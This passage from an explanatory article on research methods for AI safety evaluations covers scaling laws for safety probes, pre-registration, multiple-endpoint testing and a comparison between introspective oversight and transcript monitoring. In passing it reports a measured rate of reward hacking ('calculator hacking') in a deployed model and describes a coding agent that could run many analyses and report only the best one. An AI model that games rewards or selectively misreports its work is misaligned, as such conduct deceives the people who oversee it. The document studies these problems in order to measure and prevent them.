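| A formula from language-model training that combines size and data | 20 |
| Extend the current model's own learning curve | 18 |
| A formula that adds separate terms for size and data | 17 |

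The laws were right in 73% of cases and the best rival in 58%. Wu and Wei counted only cases in which both options could reach the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other. A real team wouldn't know beforehand whether its decision met these conditions. The laws' lead of seven cases could also be due to chance. Even if the 45 cases were independent, a sign test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the laws and the best rival disagreed in at most nine of them. The p-value is 0.039 with eight wins and one loss, but 0.065 with nine wins and two losses.

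The laws can also indicate which of the two probe designs to use. Wu and Wei tested this on 200 random combinations of task, model and number of labels. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of these cases, compared with 68% for a simple rule of using the larger probe above 10,000 labels. The two methods' results differed in 92 cases, and the laws did better in 60 of those (p = 0.005).

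This sign test treats the 92 draws as independent, but they come from at most 36 task-model pairs. Draws from the same pair use the same predicted curves, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If each pair counted once and the laws did better in 24 of 36, about the same proportion, the p-value would be 0.065. The laws are probably better than the simple rule, but a p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence. The choice also matters little, since choosing the worse probe added only 0.006 to the error on average.

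### New models, familiar tasks

All these tests held out larger models, but they evaluated each probe on the same task it was trained on. The results therefore cannot show whether a probe trained on truth judgement would detect sycophancy, or whether more labels would help it do so.

The constants do not carry over between tasks either. For the larger probe on Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei found:

| Task | A | α | B | Typical miss |
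|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth judgement | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.030 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.030 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.040 |
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.040 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.025 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.045 |

B varies by a factor of about 30. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 1,000 labels, the predicted error is 0.32 with the truth-judgement constants and 0.08 with the prompt-injection constants. The measured error for prompt injection was between 0.15 and 0.20, about 2 to 2.5 times the value predicted with that task's own constants.

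This is because the shape of the curve differs too. The simpler probe's label law has an extra constant that lets the error fall more gradually. Adding that constant to the larger probe's law reduces the typical miss from 0.045 to 0.015 on prompt injection and from 0.040 to 0.012 on general harm, but makes little difference on most other tasks. A team with a new behaviour to detect therefore has to collect labels for it, train probes on several small models, refit the constants, and check the curve's shape. Wu and Wei acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how closely a new task will follow the law.

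Probe error fell with model size on all six tasks, roughly as a power law. If these tasks were independent random draws, error could fall this way on 61% to 100% of similar tasks. But the six tasks use only three kinds of source material (facts, moderated content and harmful requests). If each kind counts as one result, the lower end of that range drops to 44%.

### How often is performance predictable?

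Better evidence on this comes from ordinary language-model benchmarks, which researchers call downstream tasks because models are not trained on them directly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how benchmark scores relate to a model's loss on ordinary text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

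The 39% depends on defining "predictable" as a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation. A task where performance jumps suddenly may follow an S-shaped curve, but such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Results also depend on the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, even though both trained models on some of the same data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to verify a scaling law in their own setting, but say that better methods may make such laws more reliable.

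In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple are more optimistic. They fitted a power law for the logarithm of accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks and predicted results for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points, but each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show which is right.

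The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models consistently and excluded results less than 5 points above chance from the power-law fit. Some of the irregular tasks in the study by Lourie and colleagues are irregular because weak models perform at chance on them. A forecast can also be close without the right formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), S-shaped laws predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%, compared with 1.99% for a neural network with no assumed formula.

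Scores near zero are a problem because they show no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving models part of a worked solution, for example with most of its words masked, and varying how much they reveal. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with both hint size and model scale. The researchers fit one formula relating accuracy to both, and use it to predict a larger model's score with no hint. Across three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. They chose combinations of benchmark and model family in which some models scored zero and others did not, so the improvement applies to cases where ordinary scaling laws have the most trouble. Safety researchers could try something similar when a predictor trained on little data does no better than chance, but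 they would need graded hints for a detection task, and nobody has shown that these would work.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Researchers can also check beforehand whether a benchmark is likely to support a forecast. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), propose a measure with two parts:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

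noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their average score

Suppose several probes trained with similar resources score between 0.70 and 0.90 on a task, with an average of 0.80, and one probe's last checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The signal is 0.25, the noise is about 0.0125, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20. If the scores ranged only from 0.78 to 0.82 and the standard deviation were 0.02, the ratio would be about 2, and the ranking of the probes would be unreliable.

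Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in how well small models' rankings matched those of larger ones. Noise alone explained 43% of the variation in the error of scaling-law predictions. Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a shorter account of the work, reports extreme prediction errors of below 0.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, and 15.7% on MBPP, a much noisier set of programming problems.

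A smaller benchmark can have a higher ratio. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a higher ratio together than all 57, and Heineman and colleagues found that small models' rankings on those 16 matched larger models' rankings slightly more often. Changing the metric often helped more. When they scored MBPP by the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, instead of counting correct programs, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and the error of the scaling-law prediction fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. The change reduced the prediction error on 73% of benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

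Safety researchers already get some of this benefit from AUROC, which uses a predictor's scores and not just its yes-or-no answers. They could also use the ratio to drop tasks that are too noisy. But if they calculate it from versions of their own predictor trained on different amounts of data, the tasks with the largest gains will tend to have the strongest signal, and keeping only those tasks would exaggerate the average gain. Calculating the ratio from other predictors, trained on equal amounts of data, would largely avoid this.

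## Deciding the analysis before seeing the results

Researchers can reasonably drop noisy tasks from a study or keep them. If the researchers in the imaginary study decide after seeing the averages with and without those tasks, they will tend to prefer the choice with the larger gain, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. They are more likely to recheck a task's labels if AUROC fell on it than if it rose.

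A scaling study leaves at least six such decisions open:

| Decision | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 30; without those near an AUROC of 1; without those near 0.5; without either | 4 |
| Metric | AUROC; the logarithm of the error; the share of unsafe items caught at a fixed false-alarm rate | 3 |
| Data sizes | Smallest against largest; a line through all four sizes; 10,000 against 1,000,000 | 3 |
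| Seeds | One training run per size; the average of three | 2 |
| Exclusions | Every item; only items on which two labellers agree | 2 |
| Stopping point | The last checkpoint; the best checkpoint on validation data | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 288 analyses, any of which could appear in a paper without raising eyebrows.

Suppose more data makes no difference. An analysis fixed beforehand then has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. The 288 analyses share most of their data, so assume that the results of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The best result will then average about 1.3 standard errors above zero, or 0.015 AUROC, which is half the gain in the imaginary study. It will be significant about 23% of the time, or about 14% if the correlation is 0.9. Both correlations are guesses, but even 14% is more than five times the intended error rate.

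A team can inflate its result without running all 288 analyses. If it makes each decision once, based on the results so far, it completes only one analysis, but different results would have led it to a different one. For example, whether the team counts WeirdChat as one evaluation or two could determine whether the observer's lead over the self-reporting assistant is statistically significant.

### What a registration fixes

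Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, data and analysis before anyone knows the results. For the imaginary study, the record might specify all 30 tasks with equal weight, the gain in AUROC from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples, the average of three training runs, every item, the last checkpoint and a paired t-test. The researchers may still run the other 287 analyses, but they have to present them as exploratory. A vague registration, such as "Performance will improve on held-out tasks", achieves much less because it is compatible with all 288 analyses.

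Pre-registration doesn't add tasks, so the study still can't reliably detect a gain below 0.034. It also doesn't make the tasks representative. If the team chose the 30 tasks that were easiest to build, pre-registration only records that choice. It also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing or one whose tasks leaked into the training data.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) at direct costs of more than $500,000 a year each. Every trial published in 2000 or later had been registered in advance on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, which meant declaring its main outcome, while none of the earlier trials had.

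| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those teams had chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

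Registration began for all the trials at the same time, around 2000, so anything else that changed then could also explain the difference in results. Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities. The share of trials with a placebo group was 60% before and 64% after, which counts against the idea that new drugs faced tougher competition. Industry supported 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have produced more positive results, if anything. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, or that NHLBI's closer involvement in later trials affected the results.

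The later trials' main outcomes may have been harder to improve, but that can't explain most of the drop. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, the main outcome was an indirect measure, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. Only four of the later trials used an indirect measure, and the rest counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Even among the trials that counted these events, the share that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

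Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. The 12 successes on other outcomes are better evidence about flexibility than the fall from 57% to 8%, because they don't depend on comparing two periods. They show how many teams could have reported a positive result by choosing a different outcome, though some of those benefits may have been real.

### Registered reports in psychology

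In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and, before the results exist, decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

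They suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the difference. The comparison can't separate the two, because registered reports stop journals from rejecting disappointing results and stop authors from reshaping the analysis. Authors may also choose the format for different kinds of hypotheses, for example when they want to replicate a contested finding that they doubt. Poor workmanship in registered reports is a less likely explanation. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes an observational study in which peer reviewers rated registered reports higher than comparison articles on 19 criteria.

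Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's commitment to publish, has a weaker record. Positive results were about as common in 193 pre-registered psychology studies (69%) as in 193 similar studies without pre-registration (68%). The pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and more often included a power calculation. Writing the plan down may therefore improve a study's design even if it doesn't constrain the analysis. That could be the larger benefit for a safety team with 30 tasks, because the team could use a power calculation to learn beforehand which effects are too small to detect with 30 tasks.

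### A registered safety study

Pre-registration is rare in AI safety evaluation. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used it to study whether models that give safe answers when called directly still do so inside a scaffold. The study covers six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in four configurations:

- **Direct.** The model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct.** The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
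- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

Four benchmarks test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether the model refuses the right requests. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses to their 2,617 items. Most of the excluded responses (2,000) came from the wrong version of Gemini.

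The registration set out the hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin. A scaffold would count as equivalent to a direct call if its effect on the rate of safe responses was within 2 percentage points either way.

| Scaffold | Change in safe responses (points) | 95% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | yes |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | yes |
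| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | no |

The first two effects are statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard. Without that standard, an author could have presented the same 0.8 points as evidence of harm or of safety, depending on which made the better paper.

Map-reduce lowered scores partly by changing the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the answer options almost never reached the calls that handled the separate parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing.

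Only one of four registered predictions about particular benchmarks held. It was that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy, and the reduction was 2.1 points. One of the failed predictions shows more clearly why registration is useful. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would make models choose "unknown" more often when a question about social groups didn't give enough information to answer it. The multi-agent scaffold raised the rate from 96.8% to 98.6%, but ReAct did not raise it, so Gringras counts the prediction as unconfirmed. Without the registration, an author could have written the introduction around the multi-agent result.

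### Departures from the plan

Gringras lists the study's deviations from its registered plan. The paper uses a simpler regression than the registered mixed model, adds a sixth model, and limits the main analysis to short prompts. A configuration error also halved the planned output limit for the scaffolds.

A change in how refusals were scored had more serious consequences. The registered plan was to use a language model as judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek V3.2, an apparent drop of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6 with the language model judge. The revised paper returned to the registered method. Registration hadn't prevented the departure, but it showed that this method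 hadn't been chosen for its results.

The plan also contained a mistake. The items registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after some data collection had begun, and kept the originals as a control. The one successful prediction therefore rests on items that were not in the original plan. In a second registration, for a follow-up with 14,400 responses, Gringras said the items would be new. All 600 came from the main study instead, and the paper omits the registered tests, so it presents the follow-up as purely descriptive.

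Gringras also used a specification curve, a method that involves running many reasonable analyses and reporting all of them. The main curve has 18 analyses, which vary the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18, the multi-agent scaffold in 15 and ReAct in 12. A wider curve of 384 analyses covers nine decisions. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of the 256 analyses that included it. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the analyses, although safety declined slightly in the registered analysis. Readers can trust the direction of the map-reduce effect on these benchmarks, but not that of the multi-agent effect.

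### Four benchmarks and a ranking

This study was registered, but it still covered only four benchmarks. The narrow interval for map-reduce comes from resampling items while holding those benchmarks fixed. The effects were −19.3 points for truthfulness, about −8 for bias, +0.4 for sycophancy and +8.4 for refusals. If these four were a random sample of safety benchmarks, the average effect would be about −5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −24 to +14. The study is therefore strong evidence about these four benchmarks but provides very little evidence about any others.

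The same shortage undermined the study's most striking early claim. The project page by Gringras reported that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks", with a reliability of 0.000. Reliability here measures how consistently the benchmarks separate the models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The revised paper reports a reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With only four benchmarks, we can't tell whether a safety ranking is worthless or very good. The results still give no support for relying on a single overall score, as the paper now concludes.

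A narrower reversal has better support. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple-choice answers, and Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended ones. Each lead is only about two standard errors, but a 30-point swing between formats is harder to explain by chance. Part of the swing may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones.

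### Choosing questions by a salted hash

A team that can't register a whole study can still commit to one decision in advance. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) did this for the choice of test questions. They study which model outputs experts should label to correct a flawed automatic judge before developers train a model to score well with that judge. One experiment uses trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement.

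A hash function turns any text into a string of digits that looks random but is always the same for the same text. A salt is an extra piece of text, added before hashing, that changes all the results. The selection works as follows:

1. List every eligible question.
2. Add the salt to each question and compute the hash.
3. Sort the questions by hash and take as many as needed from the top.

Nobody can use their judgement to steer this selection towards easy questions, and anyone with the list and the salt can check it. Dandapanthula and colleagues selected four separate panels this way, with 16, 32, 32 and 64 questions, "so that no outcome informed selection". Before measuring any model, they checked the answers against web sources. They dropped the questions they couldn't confirm and didn't replace them, which left 15, 29, 27 and 58.

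With similar numbers of labels per question, their method brought the model's error rate to between 1.7% and 2.7% on all four panels, with either of two judges, while labelling the model's ordinary outputs left the error rate above 33%. The main text reports results from the largest panel, but the other three gave similar results, so this choice made no difference.

The researchers in the imaginary study could use a salted hash to choose 30 tasks from a list of 90, but they could still bias the selection by trying several salts. If they had already measured the gains on all 90 tasks, trying 20 salts and keeping the one with the highest average gain would inflate that average by about 0.018. Publishing the salt prevents this only if they do so before testing the tasks. A safer salt is a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a future lottery draw.

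### Forecasts that can fail

A forecast is a short form of registration, because it states in advance what result would count against a method. Wu and Wei recorded their predictions for larger models before measuring those models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's own releases. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts for GPT-5.4 in real use.

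The team froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they included an update to the method made after the model's release. Two of the registered hypotheses compared the forecasts with simpler ones:

- **No change from the previous model.** The new method was better on 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the hypothesis had no support (p = 0.66).
- **A forecast from deliberately difficult prompts.** The new method had lower error on 6 of the 9 categories that allowed a comparison. The registered test, which also takes account of the size of the differences, gave p = 0.047.

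The second result is marginal. With nine categories there are 512 ways to flip the signs of the differences, and 24 of them gave a result at least as favourable as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.047. The test was one-sided, which is legitimate if the direction is fixed beforehand. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.094.

The paper emphasizes the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The new method beat the no-change forecast on 8 of them. Focusing on these categories is sensible, since a no-change forecast is bound to do well when little changes. But nobody could have known before release which categories would change this much, so a developer couldn't have chosen to use the forecasts only for those. Because the team had registered the comparison over all 20 categories, readers can see that the method's advantage depends on selecting these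 11.

One forecast clearly failed. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

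A team studying training data could register a forecast for its next training set. In the imaginary study, a straight line predicts an average AUROC of 0.840 with 10 million examples, while the flattening curve predicts 0.832. With 200 items per task, that difference is only about one standard error, even if the claim is limited to these 30 tasks, so almost any result would be consistent with both. The team would need well over 1,000 items per task to distinguish between them.

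### Objections from machine learning

Repeating an experiment on new tasks is a better safeguard than registering the analysis in advance, but safety researchers lack new tasks. Machine learning experiments are easy to rerun on the old tasks, but if an analysis looked good because it happened to suit those tasks, it will look good again. In the imaginary study, differences between the 30 tasks account for 61% of the variance in the measured gains, and a rerun would use the same 30. Easy reruns also give researchers more results to choose from.

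AI agents make this worse, since a coding agent could run all 288 analyses and report the best without its user seeing the others. They also let researchers produce a full specification curve with little effort, provided that the agent logs every analysis. Agents also raise a problem of independence. Gringras built most of the evaluation software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points and made the effects of the other two scaffolds statistically insignificant.

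A harder objection is that researchers can run the test first and register the plan afterwards. A medical team can't know how patients will respond before treating them, but a safety team may already have the predictor and all 30 tasks on the same computer. The registration date doesn't show which results the team had already seen. The best remedy is to test on something that doesn't exist yet, such as an unreleased model or scenarios that another team will write. Alternatively, an outsider can withhold the labels until the team submits its predictions. If neither is possible, the team can at least state which results it has already seen, so that hiding any would require a false statement rather than just an omission.

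Early research also has to explore, and a rigid plan could stop a team from following up a surprise. Pre-registration allows such follow-ups as long as the paper labels them exploratory. Gringras compared multiple-choice with open-ended questions only because the main results had suggested that format mattered. Gringras froze the design before collecting any of the 4,400 new responses, but still calls the comparison exploratory. Hofman and colleagues (2023) have extended pre-registration to predictive modelling, and Gringras cites their work as a sign that pre-registration can work in computational research.

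Exploring on some tasks and confirming on others makes the confirmatory test less sensitive, which is a problem when tasks are scarce. If the researchers in the imaginary study explore on ten of their 30 tasks and keep 20 for the registered test, the smallest gain they can reliably detect rises from 0.034 to about 0.042. They might do better to explore on public datasets that are too small or too noisy for the main test, and keep all 30 tasks for the registered test.

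## Primary and secondary endpoints in research reports

A registered study can measure a dozen outcomes, so its plan must name the one that decides the main question. Drug regulators ask companies to rank outcomes for this reason. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) for companies seeking drug approval in Europe, Japan or the United States. It separates confirmatory trials, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory trials, in which researchers may choose a hypothesis after seeing data. One trial can have both confirmatory and exploratory parts, but the protocol (the written plan) must distinguish them. ICH also advises generally having only one primary variable per trial, the measurement that gives the most convincing evidence on the trial's main objective.

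### What each kind of result allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail in its later guideline, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Primary endpoints determine whether a trial met its objective. Secondary endpoints support the main result or show a further benefit, and researchers test them formally only after the primary endpoint succeeds. All other endpoints are exploratory, including any that researchers planned but left out of the formal tests.

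In the imaginary study, the ranking would allow these statements:

| Result | What it supports | What the researchers may write |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The main conclusion | "More data raised average AUROC on tasks of this kind." |
| Secondary, after the primary succeeds | A further conclusion, if the plan allows for the number of tests | "The gain also appeared with a second monitored model." |
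| Secondary, after the primary fails | An estimate, with no claim of significance | "We did not show an average gain. AUROC rose by 0.037 with a second monitored model." |
| Exploratory | A hypothesis for another study | "The gain may be larger on sycophancy tasks." |

A failed secondary endpoint limits what researchers can claim, but it does not invalidate the main result. In drug development, according to the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, such a failure "does not doom a candidate treatment".

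The outcome that matters most is sometimes a secondary endpoint. Some cancer trials use the time until the disease progresses as the primary endpoint and survival as a secondary one. An effect on progression is often larger and appears sooner, and later treatments can obscure an effect on survival. The FDA accepts this choice because a trial too small to detect an effect on survival can't usefully test for one.

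*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting randomised trials. For each primary and secondary outcome, it requires the measurement, the way of analysing it, the method of aggregation and the time point. For the imaginary study, these could be AUROC, the change between two training-set sizes, the unweighted average over tasks, and the last checkpoint. The checklist also requires an effect size and its precision for each outcome, so authors who follow it can't leave out the ones that failed.

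### Several chances to succeed

If more data makes no difference, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95^k

If tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. The FDA counts only false findings of benefit, which have a 2.5% chance in each test, and gets about 22% for ten tests. Tests on the same 30 tasks are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but the chance of at least one false positive still exceeds 5%.

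Suppose the researchers in the imaginary study also train predictors for a second language model, and obtain these results for an increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples:

| Endpoint | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in AUROC | +0.030 | 0.016 |
| Average gain with the second monitored model | +0.037 | 0.004 |
| Tasks that improved | 21 of 30 | 0.043 |
| Share of unsafe items caught, with 5% false alarms | +1 percentage point | 0.40 |

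Without a correction, three of the four results are significant. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be below 0.0125, and only the gain with the second model meets that threshold.

Holm's correction also keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, but it relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Compare the smallest p-value, 0.004, with 0.05/4, or 0.0125. It is significant.
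2. Compare the next, 0.016, with 0.05/3, or 0.0167. It is significant, but only just.
3. Compare the next, 0.043, with 0.05/2, or 0.025. It is not significant, so the procedure stops, and the remaining result is not significant either.

Holm's correction works no matter how strongly the endpoints are correlated. But it treats them all as equally important, so adding a minor endpoint can make the main result non-significant. If the researchers had added a fifth endpoint with a p-value of 0.50, the second threshold would have been 0.0125, and the average gain would no longer have been significant.

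Fixed-order testing avoids this by testing the endpoints in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first failure. Suppose the order is the average gain, the share of unsafe items caught, the gain with the second model, and the number of tasks that improved. If the average gain passes and the share caught fails, the researchers can't claim a significant gain with the second model, even though its p-value is 0.004. They could have claimed that gain if they had placed it ahead of the share caught.

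The researchers can also combine the methods by testing the primary endpoint at 5% and applying Holm's correction to the secondary endpoints only if the primary succeeds. Statisticians call this gatekeeping. The thresholds for three secondary endpoints are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the second model passes and the number of improved tasks fails.

| Procedure | Average gain | Second model | Tasks improved | Share caught |
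|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bonferroni | no | yes | no | no |
| Holm | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fixed order, share caught second | yes | not tested | not tested | no |
| Average gain first, then Holm | yes | yes | no | no |

Every row uses the same data, so researchers who choose a procedure after seeing the p-values can choose their conclusions. Gatekeeping suits the imaginary study because it protects the main result and doesn't require the researchers to guess which secondary endpoint will succeed. But if the primary endpoint had failed, say with an average gain of 0.02 and a p-value of about 0.10, the researchers could not have claimed any secondary result as confirmed.

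### When every endpoint must succeed

Some claims need more than one success. The FDA gives the example of migraine, which causes pain and often nausea or sensitivity to light or sound. A migraine trial can have two co-primary endpoints, pain and each patient's most bothersome other symptom, and succeed only if the drug has a significant effect on both. This trial needs no correction for multiple testing because there is only one way to succeed. A trial of a burn treatment that counted either faster healing or less scarring as a success would need one.

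Co-primary endpoints would suit a claim that more data makes a predictor better in practice. The researchers could require both a higher average AUROC and a larger share of unsafe items caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The results above would fail this test because they show no clear improvement in the share caught.

Requiring both endpoints to succeed lowers power. With 80% power on each of two independent endpoints, the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The imaginary study has only 70% power to detect a true average gain of 0.03, so adding an independent endpoint with the same power would reduce the chance to 49%. Raising it to 80% requires about 90% power on each endpoint, which for the average gain means about 50 tasks instead of 38. The loss is smaller if the endpoints tend to succeed together, as they probably would on the same tasks. FDA rejects making up for the loss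 by testing each co-primary endpoint at a significance level of 6% or 7%, because that would weaken the evidence for each one.

### Outcomes switched between plan and paper

Ranking endpoints constrains authors only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for 67 trials published by five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

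Even by this lenient standard, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each. The journals published 23:

| Journal | Letters published | Response |
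|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 0 of 20 | There is no space for every outcome, and readers can compare the paper with the protocol themselves |
| *JAMA* | 0 of 11 | Inaccurate registry entries are more a matter for the people who oversee the registries |
| *The Lancet* | 16 of 20 | The editors gave no view of their own and left replies to the trials' authors |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 of 5, some only online | Registry entries are often vague or outdated, and planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong |
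| *BMJ* | 2 of 2, as online comments | The journal formally corrected one trial |

The argument about space is weak, since the same papers reported hundreds of unplanned outcomes. Readers could check for themselves, but checking each trial took the researchers one to seven hours.

The editors of *Annals* made a better argument when they wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". A trial's plan can contain mistakes. Under CONSORT, authors can change the plan but should declare and explain the changes, which they rarely did in these papers. Only about 14% of the new outcomes were declared as new.

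These counts don't show why authors changed their outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which eight studies examined this question and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Comparisons between the five journals are also unreliable. The *BMJ* had the lowest share of correctly reported primary outcomes, 25%, but that was one of only four outcomes.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites another audit, in which 62% of 102 trial reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, and none mentioned the change. Some protocols don't designate a primary outcome at all, which leaves the authors free to choose one later. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for protocols, reports that this was true of 18% of protocols in a Swiss sample and 25% in a Danish one.

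### A primary metric without a dated plan

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* names non-reasoning AUROC as its primary metric, which scores immediate answers by their probabilities. The observer averages 0.907 on this metric across the five evaluations, and GLM-5.3, a much larger model used as the external transcript monitor, averages 0.828.

The paper also reports a second metric, for which each method reasons before stating a probability. On this metric, the observer averages 0.823 and the monitor 0.822.

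Since the paper doesn't mention a registration or a dated plan, the word "primary" tells readers which result the researchers emphasise, but not when they chose it. They may have chosen it before testing, for example because answer probabilities vary continuously while stated percentages are coarse. They may also have chosen it after seeing which metric favoured the observer. The ranking affects what the comparison with the transcript monitor shows:

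| Ranking, if fixed beforehand | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Non-reasoning primary, reasoning secondary | The observer is better at immediate answers, with no lead after reasoning |
| Reasoning primary, non-reasoning secondary | The study does not show that the observer is better |
| Both co-primary | The study does not show that the observer is better |

The observer leads by 0.079 on one metric and 0.001 on the other, and the difference between these leads is too large to attribute to item sampling. The two modes give different results, so correcting for two tests would not settle the main issue, which is how far the conclusion extends. The evidence supports the claim that introspective oversight outperforms transcript monitoring only for immediate answers.

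There is a good practical argument for the researchers' choice. A developer can run each method in whichever mode works better, and with that choice the methods score 0.907 and 0.828. Immediate answers also use far fewer tokens. By the end of training, the observer's reasoning averaged about 1,700 tokens, and GLM-5.3 used about 6,100 per judgment on one of the evaluations.

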